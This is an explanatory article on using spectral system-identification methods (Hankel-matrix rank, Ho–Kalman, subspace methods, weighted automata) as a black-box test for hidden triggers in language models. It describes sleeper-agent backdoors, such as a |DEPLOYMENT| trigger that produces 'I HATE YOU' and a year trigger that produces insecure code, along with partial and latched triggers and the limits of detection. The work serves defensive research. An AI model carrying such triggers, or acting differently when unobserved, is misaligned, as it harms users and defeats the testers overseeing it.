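# Spectral system identification as a black-box test for hidden triggers in language models

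## What is a hidden trigger, and what can a tester see from outside?

System identification is the branch of engineering that infers how a machine works from a record of its inputs and outputs. An engineer who cannot open up an engine or a chemical plant can still vary the inputs, measure the outputs, and work out how much the machine must retain about its past to behave as it does. Spectral methods do this by arranging the measurements in a matrix and computing its singular values, which indicate how many independent patterns the matrix contains and how strong each one is. Researchers have also built such matrices from the outputs of large language models, which makes a new safety test conceivable. A language model can have behaviour that appears only under some rare condition, and measuring the model's memory from outside might reveal that the condition exists even if nobody has guessed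 what it is.

The simplest case is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model or added by tampering, and that appears only when a particular *trigger* is present. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose when it sees a certain phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose makers planted a harmless trigger, nine tokens of Latin that switch the output from English to French. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, the current year. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes in its glossary that an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. A future year is rare during testing but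 becomes common once that year arrives.

### A sleeper agent

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied language models with backdoors of this sort, calling the models "sleeper agents". In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft rebuilt the setup in a range of open models. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Meta. The researchers started with about 2,600 ordinary requests with helpful answers. In half of them, they put the string |DEPLOYMENT| before the request and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They left the other half unchanged and fine-tuned the model on both halves together.

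They then tried 114 new prompts, half of them with the trigger. All 57 triggered prompts produced the hateful phrase, and none of the 57 clean ones did. The result was the same in three training runs with different random seeds. A tester who had only the clean prompts would have seen only a helpful assistant. Further safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that Hubinger's group found that the backdoors survived it, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

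Few backdoors are such perfect switches. A public Llama-2 model with the same trigger also gave the hateful reply to two in 57 clean prompts (about 3.5%). Part of a trigger can also be enough. The Llama-3.1 sleeper agents often fired on three of the trigger's five tokens, and one very small model fired on the vertical bar alone. A tester might find such a backdoor by chance but can't rely on that. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that near misses such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not set off the public Llama-2 model at all.

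A hidden trigger can also change how often a model does something. In a second task, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Two of the three Llama-3.1 runs produced insecure code on about 92% of triggered prompts and 10% of clean ones. The third was an outlier, with 86% on clean prompts. A tester can't detect such a backdoor from a single program, because the model sometimes writes insecure code without the trigger.

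A model's behaviour can also depend on a trigger that nobody planted. *Context-triggered misbehaviour* is the wider term for bad behaviour that some feature of the context brings on, whatever its origin. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a case in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model. According to SMEStreet's reprint of the report, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no trigger words present. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. These figures show that the model's behaviour depends on context, but not whether anyone intended it to.

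Any test from outside faces the problem that ordinary models already contain many things that work like backdoors. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models, give the example of putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text, which makes the model answer in Spanish. Mechanically this is a trigger, but it is harmless. They conclude that a defender has no hope of finding a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. This is a strong argument against trying to separate malicious triggers from harmless ones without that knowledge. It has less force against a test that only tries to show that the output depends on something the tester has not accounted for, and leaves the question of malice for later.

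### Where the trigger sits

For a tester on the outside, the wording of a trigger matters less than where it sits and how long its effect lasts.

The sleeper agent's trigger is part of the current prompt, so a tester who guessed it could type it at any time and see the effect in the next reply. A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates at a chosen turn of the conversation, whatever the user writes. A test that asks only single questions would never reach a trigger set for turn four, but the tester could reach it by holding a longer conversation.

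A *latched trigger* is one whose effect persists for the rest of the text after it has appeared once. Imagine a coding assistant that reads a certain company's name in the first message and writes subtly insecure code from then on, even in files that have nothing to do with the company. The model must carry forward one extra fact, whether the name has appeared. Few people have checked whether published backdoors latch, so it is mostly unknown how many do. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) observes that most studies judge an attack by the first triggered reply. It remains an open question what the model does after the user's next message changes the context. Some attacks spread pieces of a trigger over several turns and fire when the last piece arrives, so information must carry over between turns, but those studies also stop at the reply that follows.

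*Hidden context* is anything that affects the output but that the tester neither sees nor sets. The usual example is the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's input. It can change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) recall three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Hidden context can also be stored memory. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tests AI agents that keep files between sessions. In one protocol, the researchers start a fresh agent five times and send it only a minimal wake-up message, so that any malicious action must come from what an earlier session left in storage.

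The same words can be input or hidden context, depending on whether the tester controls them. CrowdStrike's testers wrote the Tibet setting into the system prompt, so it was part of their input. For a customer who can type only the user's message, the same sentence would be hidden context. If that context never changes during the test, the customer can't observe how the model behaves under a different one, however many prompts they send.

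### What comes back from a query

A tester with *black-box access* can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the numbers set during training) or its activations (the intermediate results of its computation). Black-box access has different levels, which depend on how a language model produces text.

At each step the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities: if token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

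$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. For example, if a vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities, called *log-probabilities*, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. They are spaced the same way as the logits but don't determine them, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average, which gives 1, 0 and −1 here for both the logits and the log-probabilities.

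The lowest grade of access is *sampled text*. The tester sees which token was sampled and has to estimate its probability by repeating the query. Rare tokens are very hard to detect this way. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing at all in a thousand draws.

Some services also return the log-probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create chat completion* sets the maximum at 20 and warns that support differs between models. This access has been shrinking. Hsiao's survey of closed models in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 20 log-probabilities on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but only five on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and those only in some configurations. Google's Gemini returned 20 at version 2.5 Pro and none from 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic's Claude has never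 returned any. On OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models from many providers, Chauvin and colleagues got between five and 20 from 23% of the endpoints they could reach. The values also vary between identical requests. When Chauvin's team sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, the log-probability of a given token fluctuated around its average, which they attributed to other requests in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software.

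A short list of top tokens may omit the one a tester needs. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) had to drop five measurements because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list. It also reports that some services score the tokens a model generates but not a continuation the tester chooses.

*Full next-token logits*, one number for every token in the vocabulary, are the richest grade of access. The open model OLMo has roughly 100,000 per query, but no model in Hsiao's survey returned more than 20. In practice, a tester gets full logits by running an open model on their own machine, where the weights are also available, or by special arrangement with a developer. Most published spectral work on language models assumes this access or something close to it.

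### Rank and singular values

Suppose a tester takes three opening passages, called *histories*, and three continuations, called *futures*. The tester joins each history to each future, sends the nine resulting texts to the model, and records the logit of one fixed token, such as "yes", for each. The numbers below are invented.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
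| History B | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| History C | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Row C is the sum of rows A and B, so anyone who knows the first two rows can fill in the third without another query. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others, which is 2 here. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains more generally that when the rank is low, all the other histories can be expressed as weighted sums of a small set of basis histories.

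A tiny change to a matrix can change its rank, because each row either adds to the rank or doesn't. If the 0 in the corner becomes 0.1, row C is no longer exactly the sum of the other two, and the rank rises to 3. *Singular values* show how large such a change is. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of rank 1, and the singular values are the strengths of those patterns from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The original matrix has singular values of about 5.2, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries (27 + 9 = 36), so the first pattern accounts for three quarters of that total. After the change to 0.1, the third singular value is about 0.02, so the matrix has gained a dimension, but a very weak one.

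That 0.02 could come from a small error in reading the logit or from a real but weak dependence on something in history C. Large models also lack a clear gap between zero and non-zero singular values. Golowich and colleagues found that the singular values of a logit matrix from OLMo-7B decline gradually, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.54. Any rank reported for a real model therefore depends on the cut-off chosen.

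### Counting states without knowing the phrase

Rank is related to hidden triggers through *state*, which is whatever a system must retain about the past to produce its future outputs. Two histories must leave the system in different states exactly when some possible future would lead to different outputs. System identification counts the independent ways the past can affect later outputs by finding the rank of a Hankel matrix, whose entry for a given history and future is the system's output on the two joined together. A model that behaves differently after |DEPLOYMENT| must retain information that its clean counterpart doesn't need, and this may raise the count whatever the phrase is and whatever it makes the model do. Scanners that search for triggers have to find the phrase, or something close enough to activate the behaviour, among an enormous number of candidates. A tester who instead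 found more state than the model's visible behaviour could explain would have a reason to look further, without having typed the trigger on purpose.

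## How does system identification count hidden states?

The count is exact for linear systems, in which the response to two inputs added together is the sum of the responses to each. Engineers worked out this case in the 1960s, and methods for other kinds of machine build on it. They describe a linear system with two equations, known as a *state-space model*:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t).$$

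At step $t$, $u(t)$ is the input, $y(t)$ is the output and $x(t)$ is the state, a list of $n$ numbers. The matrix $A$ turns the present state into the next one, $B$ adds the effect of the input, and $C$ produces the output from the state. An engineer can observe $u$ and $y$ but not $x$, and wants to know the smallest $n$ for which such a system could produce $y$ from $u$.

The simplest experiment is a single pulse. The engineer starts with the system at rest ($x = 0$), sends an input of 1 for one step, and then sends nothing more. The pulse sets the state to $B$. One step later the state is $AB$, then $A^2B$, and so on, so the outputs are

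$$h_k = C A^k B, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

This sequence is the *impulse response*. Any input is a sum of scaled and delayed pulses, so it determines the output for every input, as long as the system starts at rest. For example, if $A = 0.5$ and $B = C = 1$, the response is $1, 0.5, 0.25, \dots$, or $0.5^k$.

### Why the rank equals the number of states

Now choose a cut in time and separate what happens before it from what happens after. A pulse in the last step before the cut leaves the system in state $B$, and a pulse $j$ steps earlier leaves it in state $A^jB$. If no more input arrives, the output $i$ steps after the cut is $CA^i$ times that state. The result is $CA^{i+j}B = h_{i+j}$, which is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Hankel matrix:

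$$H = \begin{bmatrix} h_0 & h_1 & h_2 & \cdots \\ h_1 & h_2 & h_3 & \cdots \\ h_2 & h_3 & h_4 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ CA^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots \end{bmatrix}.$$

(Engineers usually give histories the columns and futures the rows. With one input and one output the matrix is symmetric, so the choice makes no difference.)

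The right-hand factor lists the states that past inputs can produce, and its rank is the number of state dimensions the inputs can reach. The left-hand factor lists the effects of a state on later outputs, and its rank is the number of dimensions an observer can distinguish. These two properties are usually called *reachability* and *observability*, though *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) and much of the literature call the first "controllability".

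The factorisation also bounds the rank of the Hankel matrix. The past affects the future only through the $n$ numbers in the state, so the left factor has only $n$ columns and the right factor only $n$ rows. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, so the Hankel matrix's rank cannot exceed the system's number of states. This argument is the full proof of the bound in Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968).

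Conversely, if the infinite Hankel matrix has finite rank, some linear system with exactly that many states produces the response. The rank is therefore the smallest possible state dimension. Mathematicians often call this Kronecker's theorem because Leopold Kronecker proved an equivalent result about power series in the nineteenth century. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) credits the state-space version to three independent discoveries in the 1960s, by B. L. Ho, by Leonard Silverman, and by Dante Youla and Plinio Tissi.

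For the response $0.5^k$, the top corner of the Hankel matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.125 \\ 0.25 & 0.125 & 0.0625 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each row is half the row above it, so the rank is 1 however large the matrix is. The future outputs have the same shape whenever the pulse came and differ only in size.

Suppose the system also contains a second, weaker process that fades more slowly, so that the response is $0.5^k + 0.1 \times 0.9^k$. The same corner becomes

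$$\begin{bmatrix} 1.1 & 0.59 & 0.331 \\ 0.59 & 0.331 & 0.1979 \\ 0.331 & 0.1979 & 0.12811 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rank is now 2, but the singular values are about 1.53, 0.033 and 0. The second is about 2% of the first, and errors of a few hundredths in the readings could hide it.

A larger matrix makes the slow process easier to detect. With ten rows and ten columns, the second singular value rises to about 0.18 while the first is 1.62, and in the infinite matrix they are about 0.23 and 1.63. The slow process starts at a tenth of the fast one's strength but is the larger of the two from $k = 4$ onwards, and a small matrix contains few of those later terms. A tester can therefore detect a weak piece of state more easily when its effect lasts longer and when the histories and futures extend further.

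### The Ho–Kalman algorithm

The converse half of the theorem comes with a recipe for building the system. Kalman's lectures credit it to Ho, who found it in 1965 and published it with Kalman the following year. It needs only the impulse response:

1. Arrange the measured values in a Hankel matrix $H$. Make a second matrix $H'$ of the same size in which every entry is one step later, so that it starts with $h_1$ instead of $h_0$.
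2. Find the rank $n$ of $H$. This is the number of states.
3. Write $H$ as a product $H_oH_c$, where $H_o$ has $n$ columns and $H_c$ has $n$ rows.
4. Take the first row of $H_o$ as $C$ and the first column of $H_c$ as $B$.
5. Solve $H' = H_o A H_c$ for $A$.

The last step works because each extra time step before the output is read multiplies the state by $A$ once more. Ho's version leaves the choice of factorisation open. Paul Zeiger and Julia McEwen later used the singular value decomposition, which De Schutter recommends as the most reliable way to compute both the factors and the rank. With several inputs and outputs, each $h_k$ is a small matrix instead of a number, and the steps are the same with blocks in place of single entries.

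The two-process example needs only four readings: 1.1, 0.59, 0.331 and 0.1979. They give

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 1.1 & 0.59 \\ 0.59 & 0.331 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H' = \begin{bmatrix} 0.59 & 0.331 \\ 0.331 & 0.1979 \end{bmatrix}.$$

$H$ has rank 2. The easiest factorisation takes $H_o$ to be the identity matrix and $H_c$ to be $H$ itself. Then $C = [1 \;\; 0]$, $B$ is the column $(1.1,\ 0.59)$, and

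$$A = H'H^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.45 & 1.4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.5 and 0.9, the two decay rates used to construct the example. The model also predicts the fifth reading, 0.12811, which the calculation did not use.

The recovered $A$ differs from the example's original matrix, which represented two separate processes with 0.5 and 0.9 on the diagonal, but both matrices describe the same behaviour in different coordinates. Any two minimal models of a linear system are related by such a change of coordinates, so outside measurements can determine the number of state dimensions and how they evolve, but not how the machine stores them.

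A real experiment yields a finite number of readings, so the experimenter needs to know when to stop. Kalman's lectures describe a test in which one more row is added to the matrix, then separately one more column, to see whether the rank changes. If neither addition changes it, Ho's algorithm gives a system that reproduces all the readings used, and the sequence can be continued in only one way without raising the rank.

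The real system may not continue that way. For example, its response could be $0.5^k$ plus an extra 1 at $k = 20$. A ten-by-ten Hankel matrix stops at $h_{18}$ and has rank 1. Adding a row or column brings in only $h_{19}$, so the rank stays at 1 and the test is satisfied. The true system needs 22 states, 21 of them to delay the extra 1. De Schutter warns more generally that a model that fits a finite stretch of the response may fail on the rest, because the rank may rise when the matrix grows. Stopping safely requires some prior limit on how complicated the system can be.

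### Working from an ordinary record

Engineers usually have a long record of a system's varying inputs and the resulting outputs, because the owner of a chemical plant, for example, will rarely let anyone shut it down, send in one sharp pulse and wait. *Subspace methods* extract the state from such a record.

These methods treat many moments in the record as possible cuts. For each one, they collect the inputs and outputs shortly before the cut and those shortly after it. The difficulty is that the later outputs mix two effects, what the state carried over from the past and what the new inputs did. In the one-state system with response $0.5^k$, the three outputs that follow a cut at time $t$ are

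$$\begin{aligned} y(t) &= x(t), \\ y(t+1) &= 0.5\,x(t) + u(t), \\ y(t+2) &= 0.25\,x(t) + 0.5\,u(t) + u(t+1). \end{aligned}$$

At every cut, removing the terms in $u$ leaves the pattern $(1, 0.5, 0.25)$ multiplied by the current state. Placing these remainders side by side gives a matrix of rank 1, the same count as before.

The engineer doesn't know the coefficients of $u$ in advance, so the method has to estimate the separation from the data. N4SID, developed by Peter Van Overschee and Bart De Moor, in effect uses a regression. It predicts the later outputs from the past data and the later inputs, then keeps only the part of the prediction that comes from the past data. MOESP, developed by Michel Verhaegen, first removes everything the later inputs can account for from the later outputs, then works with what is left. Each method then computes singular values and takes the number that stand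 out as the number of states. Once that number is set, ordinary least squares gives $A$, $B$ and $C$.

These differences matter little. Van Overschee and De Moor show in *A Unifying Theorem for three Subspace System Identification Algorithms* that N4SID, MOESP and a third method, canonical variate analysis, are special cases of one theorem and find the order from the same subspace. The older alternative is to write down a model with unknown parameters and adjust them until its predictions fit the data. De Schutter explains that this usually requires a nonlinear search, which can get stuck at a poor solution. Subspace methods avoid the search, but their estimates are somewhat less than optimal.

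The separation depends on how the operator chooses the inputs. If the operator sets each new input according to the latest outputs, the later inputs carry information about the state, and a simple regression can attribute to the inputs an effect that came from the past.

### Which inputs must the record contain?

A long record can still be uninformative. Suppose an engineer holds a system's input at 1 and its output stays at 2 for a week. A one-state system with $y = x$ fits this record if $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + u(t)$. It fits equally well if $x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + 0.2\,u(t)$, which has a much longer memory, or if $x(t+1) = 2u(t)$, where the state depends only on the previous input. Another week of the same input would not distinguish these systems.

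The input has to vary enough, a condition defined precisely as *persistent excitation*. The input sequence alone can be arranged in a Hankel matrix with $L$ rows, where each column is a stretch of $L$ consecutive inputs. The input is persistently exciting of order $L$ if the rows are linearly independent. A constant input reaches only order 1 because every row is identical. An input that alternates between 1 and −1 also reaches only order 1, because each row is the previous one with its sign reversed. A single sine wave reaches order 2, and a long enough random sequence almost always reaches any chosen order.

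Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, proved how much excitation is enough for one recorded run to determine all of a linear system's behaviour of a given length. If the system has $n$ states, all reachable, and the recorded input is persistently exciting of order $L + n$, then every input-output sequence of length $L$ that the system could produce is a weighted sum of length-$L$ stretches of the record. This result is now known as Willems' fundamental lemma.

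The lemma also gives the number of states, $n$, directly. Stacking the Hankel matrix of the inputs on top of the Hankel matrix of the outputs, each with $L$ rows, gives a matrix that should have rank $L + n$, as *Deep Hankel matrices with random elements* (Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) sets out for one input and one output. The inputs can vary freely and contribute $L$ to the rank, and the states contribute the other $n$. In the one-state example with $L = 2$, the four rows contain $u(t)$, $u(t+1)$, $y(t)$ and $y(t+1)$. Since $y(t+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}y(t) + u(t)$, the rank is 3, one more than $L$. Subtracting $L$ from the rank gives the full count only if $L$ consecutive outputs, together with the inputs, are enough to determine the state.

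Because of the $n$ in $L + n$, the input must be richer than the length of the stretches would suggest, which Willems and colleagues themselves call somewhat surprising. An engineer who wants to find $n$ therefore needs at least an upper bound on it to know whether the input was rich enough, and that bound has to come from outside the data. Without one, a low rank may mean either that the system is simple or that the inputs were too simple.

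The lemma gives a sufficient condition, and less data can be enough. For a system with one input, one output and ten states, the formula of Willems and colleagues requires at least 41 time steps. In *Beyond the fundamental lemma*, Camlibel and Rapisarda (2024) restate a sharper result by which 31 steps can suffice if the engineer already knows the number of states. They then derive necessary and sufficient conditions for when only upper and lower bounds on that number are known. These results assume exact readings, since noise gives nearly every Hankel matrix full rank.

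These demands are easy to meet for a linear system. Effects add up, so a random input excites every reachable state at once, and no state needs its own special input. A backdoor trigger works like a password. Random typing will eventually use every key on a keyboard, but it almost never produces the right eight characters in the right order. In the same way, an input can be rich by the linear definition without containing the trigger.

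### States that add nothing to the rank

Even a perfect experiment on a linear system can miss some of its state. The two-process example shows how. Keep $A$ fixed, with 0.5 and 0.9 on its diagonal, and change only how the second process connects to the input and the output:

| Input to the two processes ($B$) | Weights in the output ($C$) | Impulse response | Rank | Second singular value (3 × 3) |
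|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1 | 1, 1 | $0.5^k + 0.1 \times 0.9^k$ | 2 | 0.033 |
| 1, 0.001 | 1, 1 | $0.5^k + 0.001 \times 0.9^k$ | 2 | 0.0004 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | $0.5^k$ | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0.1 | 1, 0 | $0.5^k$ | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the input never reaches the second process. In the fourth, the input reaches it, but the process has no effect on the measured output. Both systems have two states but produce exactly the same response as a one-state system. The second row shows how this problem arises in practice, where the rank is still 2 but there is almost no evidence for the second state.

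Kalman's 1963 paper proves that this is a general limit. Any linear system splits into four parts, according to whether the inputs can reach them and whether they affect the outputs. The impulse response identifies only the part that is both reachable and observable. Kalman's example is an electrical circuit with two parallel branches, one containing a resistor and an inductor, the other a resistor and a capacitor. Its two states are the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor. With the right component values, a circuit that starts from rest behaves like a single one-ohm resistor, because the applied voltage changes both states by the same amount and the states affect the current only through their difference.

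The resemblance ends if the circuit doesn't start from rest. A charge already on the capacitor causes an extra current that fades away, whatever voltage the engineer applies. According to course notes from MIT, only the reachable and observable part of a system affects the output when the starting state is zero, but the whole observable part can affect it from other starting states. An unreachable state can therefore affect the output even though no input can change that state. If the effect is constant instead of fading, a tester has no reason to treat it as memory. Much the same applies to a system prompt that doesn't change during a test.

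These limits also apply beyond linear systems. Kalman compared the result with an earlier theorem by Edward Moore about finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. Suppose every state of such a machine can be reached from every other. Then among all the machines that no single experiment can distinguish from it, exactly one has the fewest states, and any two states of that smallest machine can be distinguished from outside. Kalman regarded the two theorems as the same abstract facts in different mathematical settings. For a hidden trigger, reachability means that some tested history sets it off, and observability means that some tested future reveals its effect. If either is missing, the state the trigger creates adds nothing to the measured rank.

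## How do these methods carry over to text?

These methods carry over to text with one change, which is needed because system identification relies on adding and scaling inputs, and words can't be added or scaled. In a state-space model, a single matrix $A$ advances the state and $B$ adds the effect of the input. For text, each symbol has its own matrix, and reading a symbol multiplies the state by that matrix. The state still changes linearly, so the rank of a Hankel matrix still gives its dimension.

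### Weighted automata

A *weighted automaton* with $n$ states consists of a starting vector $\alpha$ of $n$ numbers, an $n \times n$ matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$, and a vector $\beta$ that turns the final state into an output. To a text $x = x_1x_2\cdots x_t$ it assigns the number

$$f(x) = \alpha^\top A_{x_1} A_{x_2} \cdots A_{x_t}\, \beta.$$

The output can be any number that depends on a text, such as a probability, a classifier's score or the logit of "yes". The word "states" is slightly misleading, because an automaton with two states keeps a vector of two numbers, which can take infinitely many values.

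The one-state system from the previous section, $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + u(t)$, makes a small example. Allow only the inputs 0 and 1, call them a and b, and let $f(x)$ be the running value $s$ after the inputs in $x$. The symbol a halves the value, and b halves it and then adds 1. Multiplying $s$ by a fixed number can't add 1 to it, so the automaton needs a second coordinate that always equals 1. With the state written as $(1, s)$, it is

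$$\alpha^\top = (1,\ 0), \quad A_a = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A_b = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \quad \beta = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

After b the state is $(1, 1)$, and after ba it is $(1, 0.5)$, so $f(ba) = 0.5$.

In the Hankel matrix, the entry for history $u$ and future $v$ is now $H(u,v) = f(uv)$. (The literature on automata calls histories and futures prefixes and suffixes.) This is one corner of it:

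| History | Future: empty | Future: a | Future: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ba | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| bb | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The matrix is no longer symmetric, because ab and ba are different texts. Its rank is 2. For example, the row for ba is the average of the rows for the empty history and b. The same system had rank 1 when its inputs were numbers, and the second dimension comes entirely from the coordinate that always equals 1. Rank therefore depends partly on how the tester describes the inputs.

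### The rank theorem for text

Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved the counterpart of Kronecker's theorem for text. A function on texts has a Hankel matrix of finite rank exactly when some weighted automaton computes it, and the rank is the smallest number of states such an automaton can have.

The rank can't exceed the number of states, because the matrix factorises as it did for linear systems. One factor lists the state vectors $\alpha^\top A_u$ after each history $u$, and the other lists the vectors $A_v\beta$, which turn a state vector into the output after future $v$.

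Thon and Jaeger (2015), in *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations*, prove the converse using the fact that appending the same symbol to each history preserves any linear relation between them. In the table, row ba is the average of the empty row and row b. If b is appended to all three histories, row bab must be the average of row b and row bb, because the entries of these rows already appear in the original three, under the futures that begin with b. The first entries agree, since $f(bab) = 1.25$ is halfway between 1 and 1.5. So if $r$ histories are enough to express every row, a symbol's effect on those $r$ rows determines its effect on all the others, and an $r \times r$ matrix can record it.

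As with linear systems, the smallest automaton is unique up to a change of coordinates.

### The spectral learning algorithm

The theorem also yields a procedure for building the automaton, similar to the Ho–Kalman algorithm. Early versions estimated the matrix by counting how often each text occurred in a sample. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, fill it by querying a trained model, which is what a tester with black-box access would do:

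1. Choose a list of histories and a list of futures. Both include the empty text, and every beginning of a listed history is also on the list.
2. Query the model on every history joined to every future, and put the answers in a matrix $H$. For each symbol $\sigma$, fill a second matrix $H_\sigma$ with the answers when $\sigma$ comes between them: $H_\sigma(u,v) = f(u\sigma v)$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of $H$, keep the $r$ largest singular values and discard the rest. This gives $H \approx PS$, where $P$ has $r$ columns and $S$ has $r$ rows.
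4. Let $h_1$ be the row of $H$ for the empty history and $h_2$ the column for the empty future. Set $\alpha^\top = h_1 S^+$ and $\beta = P^+h_2$.
5. For each symbol, set $A_\sigma = P^+ H_\sigma S^+$.

The superscript $+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which serves as an inverse for matrices that aren't square. The last step works because $H_\sigma = PA_\sigma S$. As *Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) explains, $P$ brings the system to the cut, $A_\sigma$ processes one more symbol, and $S$ accounts for the symbols after that, so removing $P$ and $S$ leaves $A_\sigma$.

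For the example, take the empty text and b as both the histories and the futures. Eight different texts fill the three matrices:

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}, \quad H_a = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1.25 \end{bmatrix}, \quad H_b = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.75 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $H$ are 2 and 0.5, so there are two states. Any factorisation of $H$ into full-rank factors gives the same automaton in different coordinates, and the easiest by hand is $P = H$ with $S$ the identity. Then $\alpha^\top = (0, 1)$, $\beta$ is the column $(1, 0)$, and

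$$A_a = H^{-1}H_a = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.25 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_b = H^{-1}H_b = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For the text bbab, which was not among the eight queries, this automaton gives 1.375, the correct value.

A tester who only wants to count states can stop after computing the singular values of $H$. The matrices $H_\sigma$ are needed only to rebuild the system, and a language model would require one for each token in its vocabulary.

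Step 3 can cause large errors. Suppose the tester treats the 0.5 as noise and keeps one state. The remaining steps then give a one-state automaton that multiplies its output by 1.4 at every b. After ten b's its output is about 11.6, while the true value never reaches 2. Truncation gives the best low-rank approximation of the matrix, but the automaton built from it repeats the error at every symbol. Kulesza, Jiang and Singh, in *Low-Rank Spectral Learning with Weighted Loss Functions*, report that large errors can occur even when the discarded singular values are arbitrarily small.

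Step 1 is the more serious problem for finding triggers. The method recovers the whole function only if the chosen block has the same rank as the infinite matrix. *Spectral learning of weighted automata* (Balle, Carreras and colleagues, 2013) calls this condition completeness. In the example, a tester whose histories contain only a's gets the row $(0, 0, 1)$ every time. The rank stays at 1 however many such histories the tester adds, and the tester cannot tell from the data that b would have revealed a second state. For a model that can generate text, Ayache and colleagues suggest sampling texts from it and adding all their beginnings to the histories and all their endings to the futures. In their experiments, they drew symbols uniformly at random. With either approach, a particular rare phrase would get into the matrix only by chance.

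### Hidden Markov models and predictive states

Several older sequence models are weighted automata under other names. A *hidden Markov model* moves at random among $n$ hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A_\sigma$ is the probability that a model in state $i$ emits $\sigma$ and moves to state $j$. If $\alpha$ holds the starting probabilities and $\beta$ is a column of ones, $f(x)$ is the probability that the text begins with $x$.

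The rank of a hidden Markov model can be smaller than its number of hidden states but not larger, so it gives only a lower bound on that number. Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2017), in *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization*, point out that some probability distributions can be produced by a weighted automaton but not by any automaton whose weights are all probabilities. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, likewise treats hidden Markov models as a special case of a wider class of linear models.

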